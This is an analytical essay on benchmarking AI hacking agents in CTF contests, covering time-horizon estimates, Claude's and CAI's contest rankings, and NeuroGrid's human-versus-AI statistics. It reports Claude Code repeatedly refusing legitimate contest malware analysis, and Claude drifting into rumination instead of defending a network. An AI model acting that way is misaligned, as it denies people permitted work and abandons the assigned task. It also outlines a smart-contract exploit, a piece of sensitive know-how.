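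Petrov and Volkov acknowledge that the choice of reference group matters in an open contest. They recalculated the horizon using different percentages of the top teams as the experts, and report that the estimates keep a similar order of magnitude. This is a fairly weak form of stability, because the estimates could still differ several-fold. Kwa and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a few of METR's own programming problems, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

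### Problems with the human times

The median human time for a challenge covers only the teams that solved it, so it leaves out a team that worked for two days and gave up. Kwa and colleagues face the same problem, and explain that it makes the recorded times too short and the models' horizons too low. They consider it most serious for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of their professionals succeeded.

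Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to the professionals METR had paid to spend up to eight hours on a task, and got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. They think this figure is artificially low, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. Contest players have even less reason to persist, since no one pays them and there are 61 other challenges to try, so the bias from counting only solvers is probably larger in Cyber Apocalypse than in METR's data.

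Using elapsed time has the opposite effect, because it can overstate working time. Cyber Apocalypse started on a Friday, and a player who downloaded a challenge that evening, slept and solved it after breakfast might have a recorded time of 14 hours for two hours' work. A player who downloaded every file at the start, to see what was there, would have started the clock on all of them at once.

A table by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggests how large such errors can be. In a separate test on Hack The Box, they compared CAI's time on 18 challenges with the time of the first person to solve each one. SpookyPass, a reverse engineering challenge rated Very Easy, took CAI 19 seconds and the fastest human 4 days and 19 hours. Two very easy forensics challenges took the fastest human more than two days each. The clock was presumably running while nobody was working on these challenges. The three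 make up 95% of the human time in the comparison. CAI appears 346 times faster than people when they are included and about 20 times faster when they are not.

The Cyber Apocalypse times should be less extreme, because a median over many teams is much less sensitive to outliers than a single first-solve time. But if most solvers of a hard challenge slept before finishing it, the median includes time spent asleep.

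Working time is also hard to estimate because the records contain only the time of first access and the time of the flag, not how teams divided the work. The average team had 2.3 players. If they all worked on one challenge together, an hour of elapsed time represents more than two hours of human work. If they split up the challenges, the elapsed time may be about right for each player. If one player opened several challenges and solved them in turn, the later ones appear to have taken longer than they did.

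Some of these errors raise the horizon and others lower it, so they may partly cancel. But there is no reason to expect them to be the same size, and Petrov and Volkov do not try to estimate them.

### Problems with the agents' results

The successes are a narrow basis for estimating what "AI" can do. The four agents solved 30 challenges, counting repeats, and CAI accounts for 20 of those. Petrov and Volkov do not explain how they combined the four agents' results. Pooling all the attempts would have lowered the horizon, because three of the agents mostly could not use remote machines. If they used only the best agent, the estimate describes CAI rather than AI agents in general.

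CAI's failures are also ambiguous. It left 42 challenges unsolved, but its developers stopped it after three hours of a five-day contest, so it may still have been working on some of them or not have started them. The calculation would count these as failures, which would again make the horizon too short.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time a task takes humans predicts an AI agent's success, using METR's updated data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Human time is a good predictor over the whole range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as human time increases. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

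Their finding applies to software tasks, and no one seems to have checked whether hacking challenges have a similar flat region. But in Cyber Apocalypse, whether a challenge needed a remote machine was an obvious predictor of failure unrelated to human time. For three of the four agents, this probably mattered more than the challenge's length.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts by the same AI system on the same task tend to end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Each agent in a contest gets one attempt per challenge, and this result suggests that a second attempt would usually have changed little. The amount of evidence therefore depends mainly on the number of different challenges, and only some of the 62 challenges inform the part of the curve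 around one hour.

### Other estimates from the same year

*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, had already measured each task's difficulty by how long human teams took to solve it in competition. The best agents of the time solved tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes, 136 times as long.

In July 2025, two months after Palisade's paper, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, a tenth of Palisade's estimate.

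Much of the gap probably comes from the human times. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Cybench uses the fastest team's time, which is shorter than a typical expert would need. Peters agreed, and added that these times were the main reference point for the study's other CTF estimates, so they could be a significant reason for the low horizons. Palisade used the median time of a group of teams, which is always at least as long as the fastest. A follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), also lists as a limitation that each model had one attempt per task, which would lower the horizon compared with a harness that retries.

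Both figures are poor measures of how long a professional would need. Six minutes is the fastest team's time in a race, and an hour is the elapsed time, including sleep, for a group of contest teams. A typical professional might take less than six minutes, more than an hour, or something in between.

Peters also estimated that cyber horizons were doubling about every five months. This trend is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves, because if all the human times are three times too long, every model's horizon triples but the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope of their own estimates than in any one model's horizon. Tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a set that happens to contain easy tasks raises all the horizons together. Errors that grow with the length of the task, such as those from sleep, do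 distort the trend as newer models reach the longer tasks. Palisade's estimate comes from one event and gives no trend.

### Cyber time horizons in 2026

Evaluators now have better measurements of human working time than contests can provide. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by the research firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, with a limit of two million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how long it can work. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

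The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives the most detailed account of a cyber horizon and its limits. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses measured expert times for over a third of its tasks and expert estimates for the rest. AISI mainly reports horizons at an 80% success rate, so they look shorter than Palisade's or Lyptus's for the same ability. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens.

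| Estimate | AI systems | Human times | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Four agents in March 2025, mainly CAI | Elapsed time of contest teams | 50% | About 1 hour |
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | Estimates anchored to fastest contest solves | 50% | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus Research | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | Ten security professionals | 50% | About 3 hours |
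| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Timed experts and expert estimates | 80% | 16 minutes |

AISI's 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be about 60 to 100 minutes at a 50% success rate, if METR's ratio between estimates at the two success rates holds. That is close to Palisade's one hour, but AISI tested a later model on different tasks with a fixed token limit, so the agreement does little to confirm the contest figure.

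In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, a figure that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also gives. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not yet know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

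AISI's tests can hardly measure Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both models have reached the top of the tests' range, as the agents did in AI vs. Humans. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

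To test models on harder tasks, AISI simulates attacks on small company networks. One network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it. AISI has only these two networks, which it considers too few for estimating a time horizon.

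## One agent in contests of different difficulty

Ranks and time horizons both depend on the contest, and following a single agent through several contests can show how much. In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests, and Alias Robotics entered CAI in five. Both companies changed their agents along the way, but the contests differed more than the agents did.

### Claude's seven entries

| Contest in 2025 | Teams | Challenges solved | Rank | Share of all teams |
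|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier, 8 February | 28 | None set (defence) | 10 | Top 36% |
| picoCTF, 7–17 March | 10,460 | 32 of 41 | 297 | Top 2.8% |
| AI vs. Humans, 14–16 March | 161 | 19 of 20 | 30 | Top 19% |
| CCDC Western regional, 28 March | 9 | None set (defence) | 6 | Top 67% |
| PlaidCTF, 4 April | No count given | 0 | None given | – |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier, 12–14 April | No count given | 0 | None given | – |
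| Airbnb contest, 24–26 June | About 180 | 15 of 30 | 39 | Top 22% |

Anthropic calls the entrant Claude in every contest without naming the model version it ran each time, and the tools also changed. But picoCTF, AI vs. Humans, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier all took place within six weeks, which left little time for Claude to improve or decline. In that period, its results went from the top 3% of more than 10,000 teams to no challenges solved.

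Claude's results differed because the contests differed in difficulty. picoCTF is for high-school students, and its challenges range from beginner to expert level. PlaidCTF is a hard contest. The DEF CON qualifier decides who plays in the DEF CON final, so it attracts many of the world's best players. After PlaidCTF, Anthropic did not expect Claude to do well in the qualifier.

Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of the seven contests. Axios reported that Claude was outperforming nearly all its human competitors in basic hacking competitions. This is a fair description of picoCTF, but 29 teams finished ahead of Claude in AI vs. Humans.

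### How the field and the challenges set a percentile

Claude's percentile had little to do with the share of challenges it solved. It ranked much higher in picoCTF, where it solved 78%, than in AI vs. Humans, where it solved 95%. In the Airbnb contest it solved only half and finished at almost the same percentile as in AI vs. Humans.

Most of the difference between Claude's rankings comes from who else entered. picoCTF included 3,927 teams that solved nothing, and many of the other teams were school students. Among the active teams, Claude was in the top 4.5%. The Airbnb contest invited teams of up to five people from leading technology companies, so finishing in the top 22% there may well be the more impressive result.

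*24 Hours, 40 Challenges* describes a 2026 result from a group of cooperating agents, built on Claude models, that ran unattended for 24 hours in BearcatCTF, an open contest. Qiushi, who built the agents, reports that they solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362, in the top 6%. They solved a larger share of the challenges than Claude did in picoCTF but ranked lower relative to the field.

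Claude's 297th place was probably a rank among people who had some help from other language models. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of data from the competition platform of CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon University institute behind picoCTF. From 2023 onwards, scores bunched together and players solved challenges faster than past variation would explain. The change sped up sharply through 2026, so the same place that year would not be comparable.

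A very hard contest also hides differences between entrants. Claude scored zero in PlaidCTF, as did about 70% of the teams, so its score does not distinguish it from most of them. This is a floor effect, the reverse of the ceiling effect in AI vs. Humans. An agent that came within one step of a flag and an agent that understood none of the challenges would both have scored zero.

Scores of zero also make percentiles hard to assign. Claude scored zero in PlaidCTF, so it has no percentile there if only active teams count, and it tied for last with most of the field if every entrant counts. Anyone who averages an agent's percentiles over several contests has to decide how to treat such results, and leaving them out raises the average.

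The two defensive CCDC contests show how a stronger field can hide an improvement. In the February qualifier, Claude placed 10th of 28 with an outdated tool for running commands, which Anthropic's researchers had given it by accident. For the regional contest, they gave it a better tool, which displayed the terminal more as a person would see it, and had it take on specialised roles, such as securing the network or responding to break-ins. Anthropic reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. But Claude now faced eight college teams that had qualified for the contest, and it placed 6th of 9.

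Both ranks probably overstate Claude's performance. In the qualifier, the organisers' attackers targeted it less aggressively than the human teams. In the regional contest, the human teams also had to defend physical equipment, such as vulnerable security cameras. Claude did not, because Anthropic could not reproduce their exact setup. There is no good way to estimate how many places these advantages were worth. According to *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), the regional contest had AI on both sides by March 2026, so Claude's 2025 rank can't be compared directly with ranks from that contest.

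### Fast starts and long stalls

In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

This pattern follows from how agents work. An agent can work on many challenges at once, so it tries most of them early. The ones it fails are mostly too hard for it, and another day of attempts adds little because repeated runs by the same system on the same task usually end the same way, as Nguyen and Fithian found with software tasks. A human team starts more slowly, because each member can work on only one challenge at a time, but it keeps learning about the hard ones.

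The length of the contest can then decide who ranks higher. Suppose an agent solves 12 challenges in the first hour and none afterwards, while a human team solves one every two hours. After 24 hours both have 12 solves, and the agent ranks higher because it got there first. After 48 hours the team leads by 24 solves to 12.

Long runs can also fill a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In the regional CCDC, one server played an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged on. The animation filled Claude's context window, so the harness automatically summarised the contents and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude. The task of logging on got lost in the process, and Claude never got into that server.

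Anthropic presents this as a failure that no human would make, which is true, but it was also partly a failure of the harness. A limit on the length of each output, like the one Turtayev and colleagues used, would have kept the fish from filling the context window so quickly, although Claude would still have had to get past the animation.

The same method of summarising and restarting caused a stranger failure in the qualifier. Anthropic had told Claude to write a summary of its progress to a file whenever it neared the limit. This generally worked well, but Claude eventually began to produce what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of defending its network. The company doesn't fully understand why. It compares the episode with an "identity crisis" Claude had while running a small business for about a month, and with the tendency of long conversations between two copies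 of Claude to turn spiritual.

It is unclear how much such failures contributed to the stall in the Airbnb contest. Anthropic does not attribute the stall to them, and the difficulty of the remaining 15 challenges could explain it on its own. Such failures matter more in defensive contests, where an agent has to keep working until the end to protect what it has.

### CAI in the Dragos contest

The best record of an agent's progress over a whole contest comes from a 48-hour competition held by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, on 29–31 October 2025. It had more than 1,000 teams and 34 challenges about industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and utilities. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) gives the score of the agent CAI at intervals.

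| Hour | CAI's points | Leading human team's points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 5 | 7,900 | 9,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 10,900 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 13 | 15,100 | 17,100 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

CAI was slow at first. Its operators had to fetch the challenges and submit the flags by hand, and because the opening set contained many short challenges, this manual work took up a large share of the time. In one reverse engineering challenge, worth 400 points, the flag was stored in the program as readable text. CAI found it in under two minutes with a simple text search, then spent several minutes checking for other flags. The server recorded the flag after 6 minutes and 38 seconds.

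Between the first and seventh hours, CAI solved 14 challenges and took the lead. It reached 10,000 points after 5.4 hours, ten minutes before the fastest human team. The 37% speed advantage that Alias Robotics advertises is relative to the average of the five teams that finished above CAI. One of those teams took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points, and without it the advantage is about 18%.

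CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges, the last at about hour 20. Its developers paused it at hour 24, and it finished sixth. They acknowledge that the pause and their use of hints lowered its final position, but the pause probably had little effect. Of the two remaining challenges, no team solved one, and only the top three teams solved the other, a program worth 1,000 points that CAI had already attempted with human help.

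The hints may have mattered more. CAI's operators took every available hint, despite the point deductions, because they wanted to observe the agent with as much information as possible. The published scores leave out the deductions and show CAI level with the fourth- and fifth-place teams, though it reached 18,900 points well before either. If the contest broke ties by time, as many do, CAI would have finished fourth without the deductions, so they are the most likely reason it came sixth. CAI's lead at hour 7 was also only 800 points before deductions, so its official lead may have been smaller or nonexistent.

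Alias Robotics' two accounts also differ on how autonomous its agent was. Its sales page, *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, states that CAI ran in "fully automated mode" and further down mentions minimal human intervention. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the agent semi-autonomous and report that people fetched challenges, submitted flags and gave minimal hints.

They also gave some of the challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that it repeatedly refused to analyse malicious software, even when they explained that the task was part of a contest. This comparison was made by a competitor and is little evidence of how often Claude refuses such work in general. But it shows that an agent can fail for reasons other than difficulty, and a scoreboard records a refusal the same way as a failed attempt.

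### Are Jeopardy contests a solved game?

In *Cybersecurity AI*, CAI's developers conclude from its 2025 results that Jeopardy contests have become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". They have a commercial interest in this claim, because Alias Robotics sells access to the model behind CAI, and the paper promotes its low running costs.

The AI agent CAI's results varied widely across five contests. It captured 95% of the flags in AI vs. Humans and 94% in the Dragos contest, and it won NeuroGrid's AI division with 91%. But it captured 39% in Cyber Apocalypse, where it ran for only three hours, and solved 73% of the challenges in Pointer Overflow. The developers' statement that CAI achieved solve rates of 91–94% across competitions leaves out those last two contests.

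Pointer Overflow ran for 64 days in the autumn of 2025, with 635 teams. CAI entered on day 51 and solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours. It stopped after running for 24 hours over two and a half days, with 58 solved, and finished 21st. The developers estimate that CAI would have reached the maximum score about 80 hours after it entered, roughly 20 hours after it stopped. That assumes it would have kept up its average speed, although it had already slowed from about five challenges an hour to about one. Its record in the other contests gives little reason to expect it to earn the last quarter of the points as quickly as the first three quarters.

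The developers also rely on peak ranks. They write that four of CAI's five peaks were in the top 1% of the field. By the ranks in their own table, only three were, because sixth of 163 and 14th of 635 are both outside the top 1%. They count the Dragos contest among CAI's first places, although CAI held first place there for only an hour or two and finished sixth.

The larger gap is that none of the five contests was as hard as PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, where Claude solved nothing in April 2025. Those results don't refute the claim outright, because Claude in April was a different agent from CAI in November and used an older model. Models improved quickly in between, and GPT-5's high placing in the ASIS CTF qualifier later that year is one sign of this. But if the claim covers Jeopardy contests in general, it needs results from the hardest ones, and the five contests included none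 of them.

The developers concede part of this in a passage on "the last 5% problem". They write that the challenges CAI still failed to solve required outside knowledge, had deliberately hidden workings or involved several dependent stages. They also write that the final 1,000 points in the Dragos contest took 24 more hours. However, CAI never scored those points, while the top three human teams did.

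They propose replacing Jeopardy contests with attack-defence ones, which they think test abilities that remain uniquely human for now. Among Anthropic's results, Claude's CCDC entries come closest to testing this, although teams there only defended. Claude finished in the middle of one field and the lower half of the other, with concessions. This was worse than its results on easy Jeopardy boards but much better than those on hard ones.

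### Elite contests since the zeros of 2025

The narrower version of the claim held up well in 2026. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares the 2025 and 2026 contests at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. Both contests had challenges of easy to medium difficulty. Only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025, but 16 teams did in 2026. At least 25 teams solved each challenge that year, although the challenges had not become much easier. The top ten teams had automated the whole process. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could solve all but a few challenges that involved searching public sources. They could even solve binary exploitation challenges that would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier.

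In April 2026, Include Security judged that AI could not solve most challenges on its own in harder contests such as DEF CON's or those of the hxp team. But teams had already solved two challenges with major help from language models at the DEF CON final in August 2025, four months after Claude scored zero in the qualifier, and by December agents could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges unaided. Former top players told Include Security that models still struggled with the internals of poorly documented software and with puzzles that depend on guessing what the author had in mind.

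CTFtime lists the DEF CON qualifier of May 2026 as a 48-hour Jeopardy contest with a rating weight of 63.22, compared with zero for AI vs. Humans. A joint Brazilian team of about 73 people solved 20 challenges and came 28th of 686. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes two of the challenges that the team worked on with agents' help.

One challenge was a radio recording that supposedly came from a classroom voting system. The team isolated 68 short tones, and an agent fitted their frequencies to 32 evenly spaced values, which suggested a code with five bits per tone. The team believed this for some time, but it was wrong. When people ran out of ideas, they had agents try one decoding after another, and none produced readable text. Another team's solution, published after the contest, converted each tone's frequency directly into a character code and kept only lowercase letters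 and underscores. The challenge is the kind of guessing puzzle that players had described to Include Security, and CloudLabs considers it a poor one.

The other challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips with network data printed on them. The strip with the administrator's login cookie, a string of eight characters, was missing. But the message that contained the cookie also carried a checksum, a short number calculated from every byte of the message. If the team could reconstruct the rest of the message exactly, the checksum would rule out nearly all of the more than four billion possible cookies. Two attempts failed because they had the wrong time in the message's date line. A third team member asked an agent to work out the time from the timestamps in the other packets. With that time, the checksum left 34,800 possible cookies, few enough to try. The agent supplied this one necessary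 step, and people did the rest of the work, including some who had spent the night copying out data by hand.

This result is not directly comparable to Claude's zero, because it came from 73 people working with agents, not from an agent alone. CloudLabs reports that the rules allowed help from AI as long as people led the work, which may be why no unattended agent seems to have a published rank there. None seems to have one from PlaidCTF in 2026 either. Vendors have made broader claims, such as the security company Tenzai's announcement in March 2026 that its autonomous agent had ranked in the top 1% across a set of contests (SecurityBrief UK, *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs*, 2026). But a percentile taken over several contests shows little about how the agent did in the hardest ones.

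The zeros of spring 2025 are out of date. The models that Anthropic entered then are several generations old, and by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was solving even the longest of AISI's tasks. A frontier agent that entered a contest like PlaidCTF in late 2026 would very likely solve some of the challenges, but how many is unknown, and the contests are changing in response. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (uzyn, 2026), a finalist's account, describes an April final in which 50 players had six hours for five challenges, which the organisers had worked hard to make sure Claude Opus or Mythos could not easily solve.

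## NeuroGrid, November 2025: human and AI fields on the same challenges

Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid from 20 to 23 November 2025 as two parallel contests, one for human-only teams and one for teams with AI agents. Teams in both had 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges, which covered nine domains and ranged from Very Easy to Hard. This made the results easier to compare than those from contests with different challenges, but an agent's percentile still depended on who else entered.

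The AI teams connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a language model call outside software. 0ca, who entered the agent BoxPwnr, had to adapt it to start the challenge servers and submit flags through MCP.

Most of the published figures come from Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, a March 2026 briefing for companies' heads of security. Both fields had the same challenges and time limit, but nobody controlled who entered either field. Hack The Box, which sells security training to companies, still calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind, and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also describes the data as controlled.

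| | Human-only teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 441 | 87 |
| Share of attempting teams that solved one | 46% | 73% |

### Results by tier, difficulty and domain

AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. Hack The Box also compared the best teams in each field, taking the same percentage from both. As the comparison narrows to the top teams, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrinks, but their advantage in speed grows.

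| Teams compared | AI solve rate relative to human | AI speed relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| All that attempted a challenge | 3.2 times | 1.4 times, among teams with solves |
| Top 25% of each field | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

If Hack The Box counted the teams that attempted a challenge, the top 5% is about 48 human teams but only six AI teams, so the figure of 4.1 times is based on the results of about six AI operators.

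The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

Hack The Box also gives the advantage for each level of difficulty. The ratio for Easy challenges below comes from dividing the two averages.

| Difficulty | Human teams' solve rate | AI teams' solve rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 19.1% | 42.6% | 2.40 |
| Easy | 5.9% | 20.1% | About 3.4 |
| Medium | Not stated | Not stated | 3.89 |
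| Hard | Not stated | Not stated | 2.97 |

Across the domains, the ratio ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, where players repair vulnerable software. Hack The Box concludes that AI does best in systematic domains and that humans remain strong in creative ones, such as coding and reverse engineering. It reports "near-parity" in these two at the elite tier, but the ratios it gives, 2.09 and 2.17, mean that AI teams solved about twice as much. Both are also higher than the 1.69 for the top 5% overall and look more like the figures for all teams.

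Agents can do well and still have a low ratio. BoxPwnr solved all four coding challenges, including the hard one, with a free model. The coding ratio is probably low because many people can solve programming problems too.

### How Hack The Box calculates the 3.2

The 73% and 46% in the first table are the shares of teams that solved at least one challenge. Their ratio is only 1.6, and a team that solved one challenge counts the same as a team that solved 30.

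Hack The Box also publishes solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. According to the report's cover, these rates cover only teams that completed at least one challenge. The average AI team therefore solved about ten challenges and the average human team about six. Hack The Box's press release gives the 16% as the rate of "top human-only teams", which must be a mistake, since the top human team solved every challenge.

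AI teams that attempted a challenge were 1.6 times as likely as human teams to solve at least one. Among teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 1.7 times as many challenges as human teams. Multiplied together, these ratios mean the average AI team solved about 2.7 times as many challenges as the average human team.

The remaining gap, from 2.7 to 3.2, comes from the way Hack The Box averages. For each challenge it calculates:

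`ratio = share of AI teams that solved it / share of human teams that solved it`

It then takes the mean of these ratios over the challenges, giving each challenge equal weight regardless of how many teams solved it. Hack The Box chose this method to stop the most popular challenges from dominating the result. But challenges that almost no human solved can have very large ratios, and these count fully towards the mean.

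One of the secure coding challenges shows how unstable such a ratio is. Players had to fix memory errors in a bus ticketing system made up of four services. Legendary Queue, a solo player who finished in the top four of the human field, reports that only three entrants in that field solved it, which is 0.3% of the 958. Each AI team that solved the challenge would add about 2.7 to the ratio.

BoxPwnr was one of those AI teams, but Hack The Box's report doesn't give the total. If there were five, the ratio for this challenge would be 13, or 20 with two human solvers instead of three. Secure coding had only four challenges, so a ratio of 13 on one of them would account for 3.3 of the domain's 5.15.

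### Does the AI advantage peak at medium difficulty?

Hack The Box calls the fall from 3.89 at Medium to 2.97 at Hard a "Difficulty Paradox" and takes it as a sign that AI has a ceiling. It advises companies to give AI tools to mid-career staff first because, it reasons, they work on tasks of medium difficulty.

The fall may come from three of the 36 challenges, two Hard and one Medium, that no AI team solved. If Hack The Box counted these as ratios of zero, they lowered the averages for their levels. Without them, the average would be about 4.0 for Hard, based on the eight Hard challenges in 0ca's list, and about 4.3 for Medium. Among challenges that at least one AI team solved, the agents' advantage would then be almost as large on Hard ones as on Medium ones.

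In percentage points, the AI teams' lead in solve rate was largest on the easiest challenges, at 23.5 points on Very Easy and 14.2 on Easy. The overall averages imply that human teams solved only about 2% or 3% of the medium and hard challenges, where even a ratio of 3.89 is a lead of less than ten points.

### The AI leaderboard and its 45 flags

CAI won the AI contest with 41 of 45 flags and 33,917 points, 1,925 more than the second-place team. BoxPwnr came fifth with 38 flags.

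The 36 challenges had 45 flags because some had several. The forensics challenge Secret Meeting had five, of which BoxPwnr found four.

This also explains how CAI's 41 flags fit with Hack The Box's figure of 32 challenges for the best AI team. If that team was CAI, it missed four flags and four challenges, so each missing flag belonged to a different challenge. No agent solved three of those challenges, so CAI would have missed only one flag that another AI team captured.

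CAI built its lead early. In *Cybersecurity AI*, its developers report that it solved 15 challenges in the first hour and reached 10,517 points after 64 minutes. BoxPwnr needed more than 24 hours to get that far. 0ca had started with a free model to save money, and in hindsight he thinks he was too cautious.

Later in the same paper, the developers write that human teams needed more than 24 hours to reach 10,517 points, and they use this as evidence that CAI works 20 times as fast as people. That figure is BoxPwnr's, and CAI was not competing against human teams on that scoreboard.

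CAI slowed down too, although its developers contrast its steady average of 787 points an hour with its rivals' decline. It earned 20,842 points in the first six hours, or about 3,500 an hour, and the other 13,075 over the next 37 hours, or about 350 an hour. BoxPwnr fell to 163 an hour in its last 24 hours, and another rival, b570n3, to 245. CAI was still the fastest of the three late in the contest, but like Claude in the Airbnb contest, it started fast and then stalled for a long time.

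### The challenges no agent solved

The three challenges that no AI team solved were Gemsmith and Mantra, both binary exploitation, and The Bank That Breathed Numbers, a blockchain challenge. 0ca reports that the top human team solved all three.

Legendary Queue also solved the blockchain challenge, and describes the solution in a second set of NeuroGrid solutions. The challenge consisted of a bank, an exchange and a shop, each a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency. The player had to empty the bank and the exchange and make the shop record a prize as collected, which took three separate flaws:

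1. The bank credited depositors with the largest amount their payment permit allowed, even if they sent less. A player could sign a permit for 300 coins, send none, and withdraw 300.
2. The exchange let customers name the price at which it bought back their shares. With a high enough price, a single share was worth everything the exchange held.
3. The shop copied some data in memory without checking that the copy had worked. If the copy failed, the shop read a zero where it expected an amount and reported success.

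The third flaw was the hardest to use. Blockchain programs run on a limited allowance of computation, called gas. The player had to supply too little gas for the copy to succeed but enough for the rest of the shop's code to finish. Legendary Queue found the exact calculation too error-prone and instead wrote small test programs to try different values. About 200,000 bytes of data and 500,000 units of gas worked.

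Hack The Box attributes AI's failures on hard challenges to a lack of creativity and novel reasoning. Solving this challenge did take ingenuity, but the last step was trial and error, which agents do readily. The challenge also had only one flag, and teams had to exploit all three flaws to get it. As with Claude's zero in PlaidCTF, the scoreboard therefore doesn't show how close the AI teams came.

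0ca attributes the trouble with binary exploitation to his agents' debugger, which printed so much text that it used up the model's context window. Better tools could fix that without changing the model.

### How the two fields differed

People chose which field to enter, and the choice probably separated them by skill and commitment. To enter the AI field, a team needed an agent, a way to connect it through MCP and usually money for the models. The human field required none of this. 0ca already had software that could solve Hack The Box challenges automatically, and had tested it on the company's practice machines. Even without an agent, someone like that would probably have placed above the average human team. Of the 958 human teams that attempted a challenge, 517 solved nothing, compared with 33 of 120 in the AI field.

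An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 human teams and 100 AI teams attempt two challenges, one easy and one hard. Expert teams solve both, learners solve only the easy one, and visitors, who open the files and leave, solve neither. The human field has 50 experts, 150 learners and 800 visitors. The AI field has 20 experts, 30 learners and 50 visitors, because few people set up an agent just to have a look. Expert teams do equally well in both fields, as do learners, so AI gives no advantage.

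| Teams compared | Easy challenge: human | Easy challenge: AI | Hard challenge: human | Hard challenge: AI | Mean of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 50% | 5% | 20% | 3.25 |
| Top 25% | 80% | 100% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 |
| Top 10% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Top 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Across the whole field, the AI teams appear more than three times as good. The advantage shrinks among the best teams because the visitors drop out of the comparison first, then the learners. The ratio is also higher on the hard challenge (4.0) than on the easy one (2.5), although nothing in the example makes AI better at hard problems.

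Hack The Box's real ratios shrink in a similar way. The company acknowledges that lower-ranked teams account for much of the 3.2 ratio, but interprets this as AI helping less skilled people solve more than they otherwise could. It uses the whole field to represent early-career staff and the top 25% to represent mid-career staff. However, the tiers are based on contest rank, and a low-ranked human team could just as well be a group of professionals who spent 20 minutes on one challenge.

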